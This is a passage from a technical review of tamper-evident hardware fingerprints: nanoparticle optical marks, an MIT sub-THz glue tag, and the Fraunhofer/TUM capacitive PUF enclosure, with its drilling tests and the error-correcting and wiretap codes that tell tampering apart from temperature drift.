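The attacker in their model tears the surface, which moves the particles on both sides apart, and then fills the gap with new particles at the original density. This restores the average distance between particles, so checking only that average would miss the tear. RAPTOR, a neural network, uses the sizes of the spots to match those in the old picture to those in the new one. It classified 97.6% of cases correctly. A much simpler method, which averages the distance from each spot to the nearest one in the other picture, was correct in 91.2% of cases. A method that considers only the worst-matching spot was correct in 54.9%, little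 better than chance.

All of this tampering was simulated, as was the natural wear that the network had to tolerate. To train the software that finds the spots, the group cut about 2,400 particles out of 40 real microscope pictures and arranged them into 10,000 artificial ones. For the tampering test, a computer generated the particle positions and sizes directly. The paper reports no test in which anyone tore or refilled a real sample.

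Wilson and colleagues also do not separate missed tampering from false alarms, and the 97.6% is the highest value the network reached during validation. If both error rates were equal, an inspector who checked 10,000 untouched chips would wrongly reject 240 of them. Coverage is another difficulty, because one picture at the resolution they give shows only about 88 by 66 micrometers, and a square centimeter would take roughly 17,000 pictures.

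### Metal particles in the glue

Waves longer than those of light can read coarser particles without a microscope. *A Packageless Anti-Tampering Tag Utilizing Unclonable Sub-THz Wave Scattering* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an identification tag built at MIT, a chip of 4.2 square millimeters that sticks to an object with glue containing metal particles. A counterfeiter can peel an ordinary radio tag off a genuine product and put it on a fake. Some manufacturers make their tags fragile for this reason, but a solvent can loosen them undamaged. The MIT group instead uses the glue as the fingerprint.

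The reader sends the tag a signal at 263 gigahertz, just below the terahertz range. The chip passes the signal through narrow slots into its silicon, where the wavelength is about a third of a millimeter. The particles are similar in size to the wavelength, so they scatter the signal strongly. Other slots pick up part of the scattered signal, and the chip returns it to the reader. The chip collects 16 different responses by switching between slots and steering the wave. Light powers the chip.

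According to MIT News' *This tiny, tamper-proof ID tag can authenticate almost anything*, a vendor would take a reading after attaching the tag and store it in the cloud for later comparison. The reader has to be within about 4 centimeters of the tag and less than 10 degrees off the correct angle.

Lee and colleagues mounted the chip on a circuit board with a hole in it and pressed samples of silicone glue containing iron powder against its back. On average, readings from different samples differed 3.6 times as much as repeated readings of one sample, or 5.5 times as much when the group averaged three readings. They then trained a neural network on 820 pairs of readings to judge whether two came from the same sample. It made one mistake on 153 further pairs, an accuracy of 99.34%. With so few pairs, the true error rate could still be between 3 and 4%.

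The samples were real, but the tag is meant to detect attacks other than swapping one sample for another. Someone who carefully loosens the tag with a solvent may leave many of the particles in place, so the new reading could resemble the old one more closely than a different sample's reading would. The paper reports no tests in which the tag was peeled off and reattached, or in which a small hole was drilled through the glue.

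### What the inspector gains and gives up

The Purdue and MIT figures cannot be compared directly with the Lincoln Laboratory or Delft results, because each group measured something different. Such differences are common with optical fingerprints, and Mann-Andrews, McGrath and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on which measures to report.

An inspector who checks the gold particles does not have to trust the device, because the mark contains no electronics. But the MIT tag's own electronics take part in the measurement, so an attacker who had recorded its 16 responses might be able to build a chip that replays them.

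The inspector, however, needs access to the surface. A microscope or short-range reader cannot work through a heat sink, so someone has to travel to the device, switch it off and take it apart far enough to reach the mark. The mark also has to cover the place where an attacker would enter. A tag two millimeters wide can reveal its own removal, but not a hole drilled into the package a centimeter away.

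Reading the mark from outside is also a poor defense against data theft, because no key depends on the mark. A thief who breaks a layer of gold particles can copy the chip's data before the next inspection.

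## A capacitive mesh around a circuit board: the Fraunhofer envelope and cover

Researchers at Fraunhofer, a German network of applied research institutes, and the Technical University of Munich took the fingerprint from a fine mesh of conductive tracks around the whole board, a type of covering that banks already used. The Philips coating had protected one chip, and Lincoln Laboratory's optical sheet had covered one side of a board. The researchers' first prototype was B-TREPID, short for Batteryless Tamper-Resistant Envelope with a PUF and Integrity Detection. According to Security Boulevard's *Hardware Envelope, A Secure Conveyance* (2018), the paper on it won the best paper award at a 2018 IEEE symposium on hardware security, and the magazine IEEE Spectrum reported on an "unhackable envelope".

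The project also had a practical motive, since manufacturers were giving up the older enclosures. They sometimes did so because the enclosures were suspected of being insecure, according to the summary of a talk by one of the project's researchers, Chaos Computer Club's *Physical Unclonable Functions* (2019).

The envelope's key comes from differential capacitances, the differences between neighboring capacitances in the mesh. Taking the difference cancels variation common to both and leaves the local randomness. When the researchers pierced the envelope with a 0.3 mm drill, the capacitances shifted enough to change the key, which made the data inside unreadable.

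The envelope required a customized manufacturing process. For their 2019 design, Immler and colleagues worked with DSO National Laboratories, a defense research organization in Singapore, and switched to flexible circuit boards, thin plastic sheets with copper tracks that many factories can produce. The cover is 140 mm square and 243 micrometers thick. A complete device would have one cover above the board and one below, fastened with adhesive and screws, plus a barrier inside the board against attacks from the side. The group plans to add resin in real products but tested top covers without it, so the results apply to the mesh and not to a finished enclosure.

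### Crossed tracks between two shields

Two of the cover's five copper layers carry the electrodes. The 16 driven electrodes, to which the circuit applies a signal, lie on one side of a plastic film 12 micrometers thick. The 16 receiving electrodes lie on the other side and run across the driven ones. The electrodes wind back and forth, so each driven electrode crosses each receiving electrode about 1,800 times. Each crossing is a capacitor of about 27 femtofarads (0.027 picofarads), and the crossings between one pair of electrodes add up to about 50 picofarads. The group calls this combined capacitor a sensor node, and the cover has 16 × 16 = 256 of them.

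The randomness comes from ordinary etching, which leaves the tracks with rough edges and slightly uneven widths. The group adds no special particles. These irregularities mostly average out over 1,800 crossings, so two neighboring nodes of 50 picofarads typically differ by about 30 femtofarads, or 0.06%.

A grounded copper shield on each side of the electrodes keeps outside signals away. The capacitance between an electrode and the shields is about 1.8 nanofarads, 36 times that of a node, so the shields strongly affect the measurement. If someone disconnects a shield from ground or removes part of it, the readings degrade and may become unusable.

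Immler and colleagues give two reasons for measuring capacitance instead of resistance, which earlier meshes measured. First, an attacker who finds the resistance of a track can bypass the track with a matching resistor, and the bypass is hard to detect afterwards. Second, resistance changes only if something happens to the track itself, while capacitance also responds to nearby objects and layers.

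The mesh can still detect broken tracks, as older meshes do. Both ends of every electrode connect to the circuit. For a driven electrode, the circuit applies a voltage at one end and measures it at the other. No voltage means the track is broken, and a voltage at the end of a different electrode means two tracks are touching. Such a voltage would overload the very sensitive amplifiers connected to the receiving electrodes, so the circuit passes a small current through those electrodes instead.

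### Subtracting inside the mesh

A difference of 30 femtofarads between two capacitances of 50 picofarads is only 0.06% of either one. If the two were measured separately and then subtracted, small errors in the amplifiers could easily exceed the difference. *A Measurement System for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Obermaier, Hiller and colleagues, 2018) describes a circuit that avoids this problem because the subtraction takes place in the mesh, before any amplification.

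The circuit drives two neighboring electrodes with sine waves of equal strength and opposite phase, so that one voltage rises as the other falls. Both send current into the same receiving electrode. With V for the voltage, ω for the angular frequency, and C₁ and C₂ for the two capacitances, the received current is

I = jωV·C₁ − jωV·C₂ = jωV·(C₁ − C₂)

where the factor j marks a quarter-cycle shift between voltage and current. The part that the two capacitances have in common cancels, and the receiving electrode carries only the current from their difference.

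In the 2019 version the frequency is 33.3 kilohertz. If V were 1 volt, a single node of 50 picofarads would pass about 10 microamperes, while a difference of 30 femtofarads would pass about 6 nanoamperes. The amplifier never has to handle the larger current, so it can have a very high gain. Its output goes through a filter to a microcontroller, which records eight cycles and calculates the signal's strength and phase at 33.3 kilohertz. The phase shows which of the two capacitances is larger. The 16 driven electrodes form 8 pairs, which with the 16 receiving electrodes give 128 differential capacitances, the PUF cells.

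The fixed frequency also improves security. In the Philips design, each sensor set the frequency of an oscillator, which an attacker might be able to pick up from outside as a faint radio signal. The Fraunhofer circuit sends the same 33.3 kilohertz signal whatever the capacitance, and every measurement takes the same time.

Equal damage to both driven electrodes of a pair can partly cancel in the subtraction and may go undetected. Immler and colleagues therefore added a second measurement that drives one electrode at a time and gives the full capacitance of each of the 256 nodes. Its noise is about 30 femtofarads, as large as the random differences, so it is too noisy to derive a key from. It can still detect large changes, such as the loss of part of an electrode.

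### From power-on to normal operation

When the power comes on, the evaluation circuit starts sending two heartbeat signals to the host, the computer it protects. One signal is a constant voltage, and the other pulses at a random frequency that the host synchronizes to. If either signal indicates tampering, the host erases its secrets. An attacker would struggle to disable the alarm with a single quick cut, because the host checks for a signal that is hard to imitate.

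The circuit next checks every electrode for breaks and short circuits, then measures the 128 differential capacitances. Each takes about 0.3 ms, so a full reading takes 38.4 ms, which is under 50 ms. At start-up the circuit averages ten readings, which takes 384 ms. The group accepts this delay because the most advanced attacks are likely to happen while the device is off, and only the start-up reading can reveal them.

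The evaluation circuit derives the key-encryption key from the average and never passes the key to the host. The host sends encrypted data to the circuit and gets decrypted data back, so malicious software on the host cannot copy the key. In the group's implementation, the circuit combines the fingerprint key with secrets stored in the chip, so an attacker would need both.

During operation the circuit alternates between checking the tracks and measuring the capacitances. It raises the alarm if

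- an electrode breaks or touches another,
- a differential capacitance moves too far from its value at start-up,
- a differential capacitance changes too much between one reading and the next, or
- a node's full capacitance is more than about 15% away from the current average of all the nodes.

The last check compares a node with the average of the others so that it doesn't react to warming, which raises all the capacitances together. An alarm erases the plaintext keys and data and stops the heartbeats. The device needs a small internal power reserve, because otherwise an attacker could prevent the erasure by cutting the external power.

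The measuring system uses about 0.6 watts. All the drilling tests compare readings from before and after an attack, so it remains unclear how quickly the alarm would react to a drill entering a running device.

### Measurements of 115 covers

Immler and colleagues measured 115 top covers with the same circuit in a temperature-controlled room and averaged at least 100 readings for each. They also measured several covers with two different circuits. Each cover gave almost the same results with both circuits, which shows that the fingerprint comes from the cover and not from the electronics.

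Across all the covers, the differential capacitances had a standard deviation of 29.6 femtofarads. Repeated readings of one cell had a standard deviation of 1.7 femtofarads, or about 0.5 after averaging ten readings. The variation between cells is therefore 17 times the noise in a single reading and more than 50 times the noise after averaging. The ratio of variation to noise for the Philips coating reached 19.

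How many bits this gives depends on how finely the circuit can divide the range of values. For a normally distributed value with standard deviation σ and intervals of width Δ, the average information in bits is approximately

H = log₂(σ × √(2πe) ÷ Δ)

During planning, the group assumed that a single node varied by 7.7 femtofarads and that the circuit could resolve 1 femtofarad. The formula gives 5 bits per node for these values. Taking the difference of two nodes increases the standard deviation by a factor of √2, which adds half a bit. In theory, 128 cells would therefore hold 128 × 5.5 = 704 bits.

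The real covers differed from this plan in two ways. The measured variation was nearly three times the assumed 7.7 × √2 = 10.9 femtofarads, although the paper describes the two as close. The larger variation helps the designers, but noise forces the circuit to use intervals wider than 1 femtofarad.

| | Interval width | Bits per cell | Bits for 128 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1 fF | 5.5 | 704 |
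| Measured, single readings | 11.3 fF | 3.45 | 442 |
| Measured, ten readings averaged | 3.4 fF | 5.2 | about 665 |
| With allowance for temperature | about 6.6 fF | 4.18 | 535 |

These are averages, but an attacker would guess the most likely values first. The group therefore bases its security calculations on min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the most likely value. It is 3.46 bits per cell, or 443 bits in total. Error correction can use up much of this total and still leave the 128 bits of a strong key.

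Neighboring cells are not completely independent, however. The group calculated that with 32 intervals, 3.1 bits of uncertainty would remain about a cell if an attacker knew all the cells around it, compared with roughly 3.9 from the formula above. An attacker who has read most of a cover could therefore guess the missing cells somewhat more easily than the totals suggest.

The measurements also revealed flaws in the layout. Two cells varied much less than the others because the cover's irregular shape pushed their values to the edge of the measuring range. A few full capacitances were far off, which the group attributes to tiny cracks where the cover's flaps bend too tightly.

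### Why 300 micrometers

The tests assume an attacker who makes holes at least 300 micrometers wide, because a hole that size must sever at least one driven and one receiving electrode, wherever it is. Tracks and gaps are each 100 micrometers wide, so the hole spans the width of two tracks and the gap between them.

Immler and colleagues defend the limit partly by citing industry practice. Test requirements for payment terminals mention tracks and gaps of 6 thousandths of an inch, which by similar geometry corresponds to a hole of about 300 micrometers. GORE's envelope should reliably detect holes of around that size. Another manufacturer promised that its housing, now discontinued, would detect 500-micrometer holes, and the tracks in the Atalla module are 1 mm wide. A new product that detected 300-micrometer holes would therefore match or outperform the older ones.

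Their other argument is that the available tools limit how small a hole an attacker can use. A probe needle may have a tip only one micrometer wide, but the tip is short, and the shaft behind it is often 0.5 mm thick. Drills as thin as 0.1 mm are easy to buy, but a thin drill can usually reach only about 15 times its own diameter, so a 0.3 mm drill gets 4.5 mm deep. The cover's surface is 7.4 mm above the board, so the group expects an attacker to need a drill of about 0.5 mm.

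The paper is less convincing on lasers, which can drill holes much deeper than they are wide, as they do for the cooling channels in turbine blades. The group argues that laser holes are cone-shaped and that even a hole as wide as it is deep would be at least 243 micrometers across, the thickness of the cover. Alternating layers of copper and plastic may be harder to drill cleanly, but the group did not test this. It says it lacks the expertise to judge chemical solvents.

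A 0.2 mm hole would still cut at least one electrode, but a 0.1 mm hole might cut none, depending on its position. It could then change only a few cells, and the error correction has to tolerate a few wrong ones. The designers can make the mesh finer. Some manufacturers offer tracks 25 micrometers wide, which by the same geometry would lower the guaranteed limit to 75 micrometers, but finer tracks also lead to more defective covers.

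Immler and colleagues also question how useful a tiny hole would be to an attacker. Certification schemes score the effort needed to get from the hole to the secrets, including expertise, equipment and devices to practice on, and do not count the hole itself as an attack. In a well-designed board, the sensitive signals run on inner layers and the chips' contacts are hidden beneath the chips, so the group estimates that an attacker would need several 300-micrometer holes or a single one 3 to 6 mm wide. This argument is sensible for a bank's security module, but weaker against an attacker with a well-equipped laboratory, plenty of time and several practice devices, because whether the attack is possible at all then matters more than its score.

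### Drilling and repairing the cover

The group carried out seven attacks with a high-speed rotary tool. The check for broken tracks would have caught severed electrodes, so they switched it off to test whether the capacitance measurements alone could detect the attacks.

| Attack | Electrodes cut | PUF cells with a wrong value (of 128) |
|---|---|---|
| One 0.3 mm hole near the start of a driven electrode | 1 driven, 1 receiving | 127 |
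| One 0.3 mm hole in the middle of a driven electrode | 1 driven, 1 receiving | 47 |
| Two 0.3 mm holes | 2 driven, 1 receiving | almost all |
| One 0.33 mm hole | 1 driven, 2 receiving | no count, severe shift in all values |
| First hole widened to 0.33 mm | 2 driven, 1 receiving | no count |
| One 5 mm hole, with repair | 2 driven, 2 receiving | 18 |
| One 0.3 mm hole, with repair | 1 driven, 1 receiving | 8 |

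Unrepaired damage is obvious. Each driven electrode is part of 16 cells and each receiving electrode is part of 8. One cell belongs to both, so cutting one of each should change at least 16 + 8 − 1 = 23 cells. At 3.46 bits per cell, this removes about 80 bits. The severed pieces also lack a proper connection to ground and disturb cells elsewhere, which explains why more than 23 cells actually changed.

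An attacker who learned all the undamaged cells would still have to guess the rest. A thousand processors, each testing a billion keys per second, would need about 38,000 years to try all 2⁸⁰ possibilities. The search would take less time than this because error correction would also fix some of the attacker's wrong guesses.

Widening the first hole also cut the second driven electrode of the same pair, and this extra damage made the attack harder to see in the differential readings. The two electrodes were now damaged in nearly the same way, so much of the effect canceled. The change in that pair's cells fell from more than 130 femtofarads to a little over 50, and most of the disturbance elsewhere disappeared. The remaining change was still far larger than an interval, and measuring the full capacitances also revealed the attack.

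The most serious results came from holes that were repaired after drilling. In one test, the group drilled a 5 mm hole, large enough to hold a probe over a chip and pick up its electromagnetic emissions, and reconnected the four severed electrodes with very thin copper wire. Only 18 cells still had the wrong value, which left about 62 bits to guess. The same thousand processors could search these in less than two months. A repaired 0.3 mm hole left 8 wrong cells, or about 28 bits, which the processors could search in less than a millisecond.

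Immler and colleagues concede that neither search is computationally infeasible. They also made the attacks easier than real ones would be. For the 5 mm hole, they opened the chip's package beforehand, left out the heat sink, and repaired the inner layer of the cover before mounting it. For the 0.3 mm hole, they used their knowledge of the cell values to choose the location. An attacker would also have to obtain the readings of all the undamaged cells, and the group does not see how anyone could do that through one small hole.

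In both cases the full capacitances changed enough to raise the alarm, but they do not contribute to the key. Like the erasure circuit in a battery-backed module, the alarm protects the device only if a circuit works properly, in this case the evaluation circuit, which must perform the check and act on the result. The loss of the key does not depend on any circuit working. The group replies that the measurement and alarm logic are inside the same complex chip, so disabling one without further damage to the cover would be difficult. It plans to look into making the full capacitances part of the key derivation, which would be an improvement.

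The margin for detecting an attack is also thin. Temperature changes typically produce fewer than three to five wrong cells, which the error correction has to allow for, and the repaired 0.3 mm hole produced eight. The cover's designers carried out the attacks themselves, tested most of them on only one cover each, and needed several attempts for some to go as planned. A better repair or a lucky location might well keep the number of wrong cells below the limit.

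The group mainly proposes making the material harder to repair. The old GORE envelope is harder to repair than standard flexible circuit boards because its tracks are fragile and tear when someone separates the layers. The standard boards are sturdy, and their copper is easy to reconnect. Immler and colleagues suggest mixing random particles into the plastic film between the electrodes, so that an attacker could reconnect a track but not restore the original capacitance. This would use the same principle as the Philips coating, but it would also require the special manufacturing process that the cover was supposed to avoid.

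### Attacks other than drilling

An attacker might try to read the fingerprint without touching the mesh. The group examined a cover in two and three dimensions with an X-ray system made for inspecting circuit boards. The X-rays passed through the copper shield and showed the mesh clearly, including a 0.2 mm test hole, but not the roughness that makes each cover unique. Even with a sharper image, the attacker would have to estimate all 1,800 crossings of each node and sum them, and the small errors would accumulate. This is good evidence that the cover resists one type of X-ray machine, but X-ray imaging continues to improve.

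Touching the electrodes with probes would disturb the capacitance the attacker wants to measure. Even a very good probe adds more than 20 femtofarads, which is close to the cells' variation of 29.6 femtofarads. The attacker would also have to open the shield at many points and connect all the unused electrodes correctly.

Lifting off the whole cover and measuring it elsewhere should be difficult because the copper is meant to bend only once and tends to crack when bent back. The adhesive, the seam and the resin would add to the damage. However, none of the test units had all of these features, so the group's confidence is based on the design rather than an experiment.

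Another untested attack, the group's "Frankenstein" attack, would replace a damaged section with a matching piece from another cover. The researchers could not try it because their laser could not cut the material. They expect a patch to be noticeable, since covers from two manufacturers, and even from different batches, differed measurably in their electrical behavior. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have since developed further physical attacks on capacitive enclosures, and countermeasures.

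### Heat, humidity and age

The group tested one measuring circuit and three covers over a temperature cycle from −20 °C to +60 °C. The full capacitances followed the temperature so closely that the cover could serve as a rough thermometer. The differential capacitances drifted much less. After a simple correction, the values of the cells the group examined shifted by less than 1.7 femtofarads. To tolerate this drift, the group had to make the intervals about twice as wide.

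To simulate aging, the researchers repeatedly dried the covers at 110 °C and exposed them to 90 °C at 85% humidity. Most cells returned to within 0.4 femtofarads of their original values, well within one interval. The exceptions were in the flaps, which had not been fixed in place and moved as the material expanded. Resin should prevent this in a finished device but could introduce stresses of its own.

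This is more than the Philips group published on aging, but the tests left out the measuring circuit because the Fraunhofer group planned to replace it with a dedicated chip. If the electronics drift over ten years, the device can lose its key even though the cover is intact. Immler and colleagues point out that the owner could then enroll the device again in the field.

### FORTRESS and the path to a product

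The dedicated chip that followed reads the 16-by-16 mesh in 19.7 ms, about half the time the 2019 circuit needs, and its noise is 0.46 femtofarads instead of 1.7. Putting the measurement on one chip also removes many of the exposed board connections where an attacker could tap or falsify the signals.

*FORTRESS* (2021) combines the envelope and such a sensor chip in a design for a complete hardware security module. Earlier papers had treated the mesh, the measuring circuit and the key derivation mostly as separate problems. The design adds a plan for the module's whole life, including shipment, and a way to re-enroll the fingerprint. It also includes a new version of the group's key management software, which lets other programs request encryption or decryption without having access to the keys.

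No product or certification appears to have followed. The FORTRESS paper describes the design as the next step toward operational use, which later work in Munich still treats as a future goal. Immler and colleagues had aimed for security comparable to level 3 of the four levels in FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic modules that has since been replaced by FIPS 140-3. Battery-backed modules from IBM and Atalla had already reached level 4.

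## Telling a drill hole from a change in temperature

Heat, aging and drilling all change the capacitances that the evaluation circuit measures, so error correction that lets a device recover its key on a hot day or after years of aging can also correct some of the errors caused by drilling. *Practical Aspects of Quantization and Tamper-Sensitivity for Physically Obfuscated Keys* (Immler, Hennig and colleagues, 2016) already treated the choice of quantization intervals and the sensitivity to tampering as one problem. Later work introduced codes designed to distinguish between these causes, and a subsequent proof showed that 128 cells are too few for the security claimed in some of that work.

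### How far the readings move

*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) uses the measurements of the Fraunhofer covers to compare the effects of heat and drilling. It gives capacitance in points, the smallest steps on the measuring circuit's scale, which runs from −10,000 to +10,000. One point is about 0.0134 femtofarads, so the noise in a single reading (1.7 femtofarads) is 129 points, and the spread between cells (30 femtofarads) is 2,241 points.

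The 128 cells form eight groups of 16, one for each pair of driven electrodes. Uneven track thickness can shift all the values in a group, so the device subtracts the group's average from each value. It then sorts the results into 40 intervals, each 500 points wide.

When the temperature rose from 20 °C to 60 °C, most cells shifted by no more than 700 points in either direction, but the largest shift was 1,500 points, or 20 femtofarads. Immler and colleagues reported only 1.7 femtofarads for the cells they examined in the same temperature test. Some of the difference may be because Immler and colleagues corrected for temperature, while Garb and colleagues only subtracted the group averages.

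A cell that reads 1,130 points at enrollment, for example, lies between 1,000 and 1,500, which is interval 22 if the lowest interval is number 0. The device stores a shift of +120, which moves the value to the middle of the interval, 1,250. The last row of the table uses a change of 50 femtofarads, about what remained in the affected cells when the Fraunhofer group's drill cut both driven electrodes of a pair.

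| | Change in points | Value after the stored shift | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrollment | 0 | 1,250 | 22 |
| Typical noise | +129 | 1,379 | 22 |
| 60 °C, upper end for most cells | +700 | 1,950 | 23 |
| 60 °C, worst cell | +1,500 | 2,750 | 25 |
| Drilling | +3,700 | 4,950 | 29 |

Noise alone can push a cell's reading out of its interval. Garb and colleagues write that 99.99% of noisy readings stay inside, because 500 points is 3.9 times the standard deviation of the noise. But a centered value has only 250 points of room on each side, or 1.9 standard deviations, which is enough for about 95% of readings. In a cover with 128 cells, six or seven would be wrong at any moment. Averaging ten readings at start-up, as Immler and colleagues did, cuts the noise to 39 points and removes nearly all of these errors.

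Heat is harder to deal with because averaging does not reduce its effect. For the key to survive at 60 °C without better temperature correction, the design has to tolerate a jump of three intervals in the worst cell. Some cells near a drill hole will also shift by three intervals or fewer, so the size of a single cell's change does not always show whether heat or drilling caused it.

The pattern across many cells gives more information. Heat raised the standard deviation of the values by only 207 points, while a drill hole raised it by 787. The drilling errors were also clustered, because cutting a driven electrode affects all 16 cells in its group. The device subtracts each group's average, which removes harmless manufacturing differences but also much of the evidence of an attack. Before this subtraction, the hole had raised the standard deviation by 3,295 points.

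An alarm for values outside the measuring range would not solve the problem. Drilling pushes some cells past 10,000 points, but Garb and colleagues note that untouched cells can also have such values, and a smaller hole might not push any cell that far.

### Equal widths or equal probabilities

The 40 intervals in the example all have the same width. The Philips group had instead chosen intervals so that a cell's value was equally likely to fall in any of them. Because most cells have values near the middle of the distribution, such intervals are narrow there and wide at the edges. With eight intervals and a standard deviation of 2,241 points, the two innermost would each be 714 points wide. The two outermost would each be more than 7,400 points wide, starting 2,578 points from the center and continuing to the end of the scale.

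A quarter of all cells would fall into these two outer intervals, where an attacker could shift a cell's value by thousands of points without changing its symbol. For a cell in the inner intervals, even a small disturbance can easily push its value across a boundary. In simulations by Garb and colleagues, equal-width intervals produced fewer errors overall.

Intervals of equal width also have a drawback. Values fall in the middle intervals far more often than in the outer ones, so the symbols are easier to guess and the helper data reveal something about the codeword. Designers therefore have to choose between a fingerprint that reacts evenly to damage and one that is harder to guess.

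The binary labels can make drilling harder to tell from a change in temperature. The lowest and highest labels in the Philips group's Gray code, 000 and 100, differ in only one bit, so damage that moves a cell from one end of the range to the other counts as a single wrong bit. Garb and colleagues found that drilling and a temperature of 60 °C gave distinguishable bit error rates with up to 64 intervals, but the two rates converged when the intervals were much finer. They concluded that the code should work directly with the interval numbers instead of with bits.

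### Blind spots

Many PUFs on ordinary chips derive the key only from their most stable cells, which the device lists at enrollment. On an enclosure, each discarded cell leaves an area where drilling could go undetected, as the bypassed cells did in the switched-capacitor designs.

A hole that cuts one driven and one receiving electrode affects 23 cells, but a device that uses only half its cells would detect the damage in perhaps 11 or 12 of them. The stored list of used cells may also show an attacker where to drill. Garb and colleagues therefore reject such schemes for the capacitive enclosure.

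### Correcting only small steps

In *New Insights to Key Derivation for Tamper-Evident Physical Unclonable Functions* (2019), Immler and Uppund proposed judging a scheme by how much tampering can go undetected. Designers had mostly compared schemes by key length and failure rate. Both measures are based on the assumption that errors come from noise, but an attacker's changes may not resemble noise.

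Ordinary codes do badly on the new measure. A Reed–Solomon code, for example, corrects up to a fixed number of wrong symbols, however large each error is. If it can correct four symbols, an attacker can change four cells by any amount and the device will still recover the key.

A limited-magnitude code corrects a cell only if its value has moved by a small number of intervals. If the limit is one interval up or down, the code needs to protect only the remainder when the interval number is divided by three, because the three possible remainders distinguish a step up, a step down and no step.

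The cell in the example was enrolled in interval 22, which leaves a remainder of 1. After typical heating, it is in interval 23, which leaves a remainder of 2. A Reed–Solomon code applied to the remainders of all the cells corrects the 2 back to 1. The device infers that the cell has moved up by one interval and subtracts 1 from 23 to recover 22.

After drilling, the cell is in interval 29, which also has a remainder of 2. The device again subtracts one step, but the result is now 28, so the key is wrong. If the cell had moved to interval 25, the remainder would be 1, as at enrollment. The device would make no correction and would use 25, which is also wrong. Large errors therefore remain in the fingerprint even though the error correction appears to have succeeded.

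Immler and Uppund calculated how this approach compares with older ones, using the noise and spread of the Philips coating and assuming 128 cells. For each scheme, the table shows the version that misses the least damage on average. Shifts are in standard deviations of the noise.

| Scheme | Largest overlooked shift in one cell | Largest overlooked shift, averaged over all cells | Secret bits |
|---|---|---|---|
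| Equal widths, no code | 5.4 | 5.4 | 267 |
| Equal widths, Reed–Solomon code | 160 | 15 | 185 |
| Equal widths, Gray labels and binary code | 116 | 13 | 265 |
| Equal probabilities, Gray labels and binary code | 112 | 24 | 320 |
| Equal widths, limited-magnitude code | 6.3 | 3.1 | 319 |

Using no code is better for detecting damage than using an ordinary one. The limited-magnitude code is better still on average because it allows narrower intervals, 4.2 noise deviations wide compared with 10.8 without a code. Most damage therefore shows up sooner, and each cell supplies more information. The 128 cells hold 439 bits of min-entropy, and the helper data may reveal up to 120 of them, which leaves at least 319.

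These figures do not come from drilling tests, and they depend on the noise staying small. A limit of one interval would not have preserved the key under the shifts that Garb and colleagues found at 60 °C, because the cell that moved to interval 25 exceeded that limit. The designer could raise the limit to three intervals, but the code would then also correct damage that shifts a cell by up to three intervals.

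The version of the code in the table can also correct up to 30 of the 128 cells at once, if each has moved by only one interval. It would have restored the key after the Fraunhofer group repaired its 0.3 mm hole if the eight cells that were still wrong had each moved by one interval. Immler and Uppund suggest stopping the decoding if too many cells need correction, which would lower the maximum from 30 to 10.

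The device could instead apply an ordinary error-correcting code, then check the size of the corrections and reject the key if any are too large. Immler and Uppund warn that the device would have reconstructed the correct key by then, and an attacker with a probe inside might capture it before the device erases it.

### Hiding the key from a worse reading

A limited-magnitude code makes the device fail after an attack, but the attacker may not need a working device. As the calculations for the Philips coating showed, someone who captures a damaged reading can find the key with far fewer guesses.

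Wyner's 1975 wiretap channel model fits this situation. A sender transmits a message to a receiver while an eavesdropper listens over a noisier line. Wyner showed that the sender can encode the message so that the receiver can decode it but the eavesdropper learns almost nothing. For an enclosure, the message is the secret set at enrollment. The intact device later receives it with errors from noise and temperature, and the attacker receives it with additional errors from the drill hole.

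To keep the secret from the attacker, the code needs randomness as well as error correction. Suppose the code turns a one-bit secret into two bits. A code without randomness might turn 0 into 00 and 1 into 11, so an attacker who reads either bit knows the secret. A wiretap code could instead choose at random between 00 and 11 for a 0, and between 01 and 10 for a 1. The device reads both bits and recovers a 0 if they are equal or a 1 if they differ. An attacker who has destroyed one bit sees a 0 or a 1 in the other with equal probability, whatever the secret is.

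Garb and colleagues built their version from polar codes, which turn many equally unreliable symbols into some that are very reliable and others that are nearly useless. The basic step takes two input symbols, u₁ and u₂, and produces

c₁ = u₁ + αu₂ and c₂ = u₂

where α is a constant that the designer chooses and the arithmetic is that of a finite field, in which results always stay within the set of symbols. To find u₁, the decoder needs both received symbols to be right, so u₁ is less reliable than a single symbol would be. Once u₁ is known, the decoder can find u₂ from either of the two, which makes u₂ more reliable. Repeating the step seven times connects 128 symbols, one for each cell, and makes the differences much larger.

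The designers then simulated 100,000 fingerprints with the changes they had measured, to find out how reliably the intact device and the attacker could each decode the 128 input positions. They used eight equally likely intervals per cell, so each symbol carries three bits. They chose equal probabilities in spite of the higher error rate because the code needs every symbol to be equally common. In their main design, the positions have these uses:

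| Readable by the device? | Readable by the attacker? | Positions | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reliably | No | 26 | Fixed zeros |
| Yes | Yes | 22 | Random symbols |
| Yes | Poorly or not at all | 80 | The secret |

Enrollment and recovery then work as in the earlier example with three cells, but with symbols instead of bits. The device encodes the 128 positions into a codeword, adds the fingerprint's symbols and stores the sum as helper data. At start-up it subtracts the newly measured symbols from the sum and decodes the positions one after another. A wrong decision can cause errors in later ones, so an improved decoder tracks up to eight possible sequences at once.

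The simulation gave 306 bits, including the 22 random symbols, so the secret itself has 80 symbols, or 240 bits. Against an attacker with a drill 250 to 300 micrometers wide, the security level is 100 bits, which means the attacker would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. This is lower than 240 bits because the attacker can guess some of the secret's symbols better than chance.

In this design, greater reliability means less security. If the designer accepts one error per 1,000 decodings of a position, the design provides 152 bits of security against an attacker. Requiring an error rate of one in a million reduces this to 100 bits, because fewer positions are reliable enough to use. At 20 °C, the full decoder recovered a wrong secret about once in a million attempts.

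The code works between +5 °C and +35 °C, a range that Garb and colleagues compare with the operating temperatures of security modules in data centers. A module in an unheated vehicle would need a different design. The code is also not designed to detect holes much narrower than 250 micrometers. Garb and colleagues acknowledge that lasers can drill holes as narrow as tens of micrometers, and they leave defense against these to thicker casings and other measures. The code has so far been tested only in simulation, with drilling errors drawn from a statistical model rather than from new holes in a device running the code.

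### How many cells a secure design needs

Maringer and Hiller calculated what any code of this type could achieve, rather than building one. Their model uses the same noise and spread that Garb and colleagues used, and a hole that destroys 23 of 128 cells, or 18%. They consider two attackers. The first taps a wire inside the enclosure and captures one digital reading before the device detects the damage. The second measures the remaining cells directly, as often as necessary and with perfect precision, but has to drill more holes. Maringer and Hiller assume that this destroys 36% of the cells, and say that they have not justified the exact figure.

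For the first attacker, the best possible amount of secret information per cell is

C = p × I

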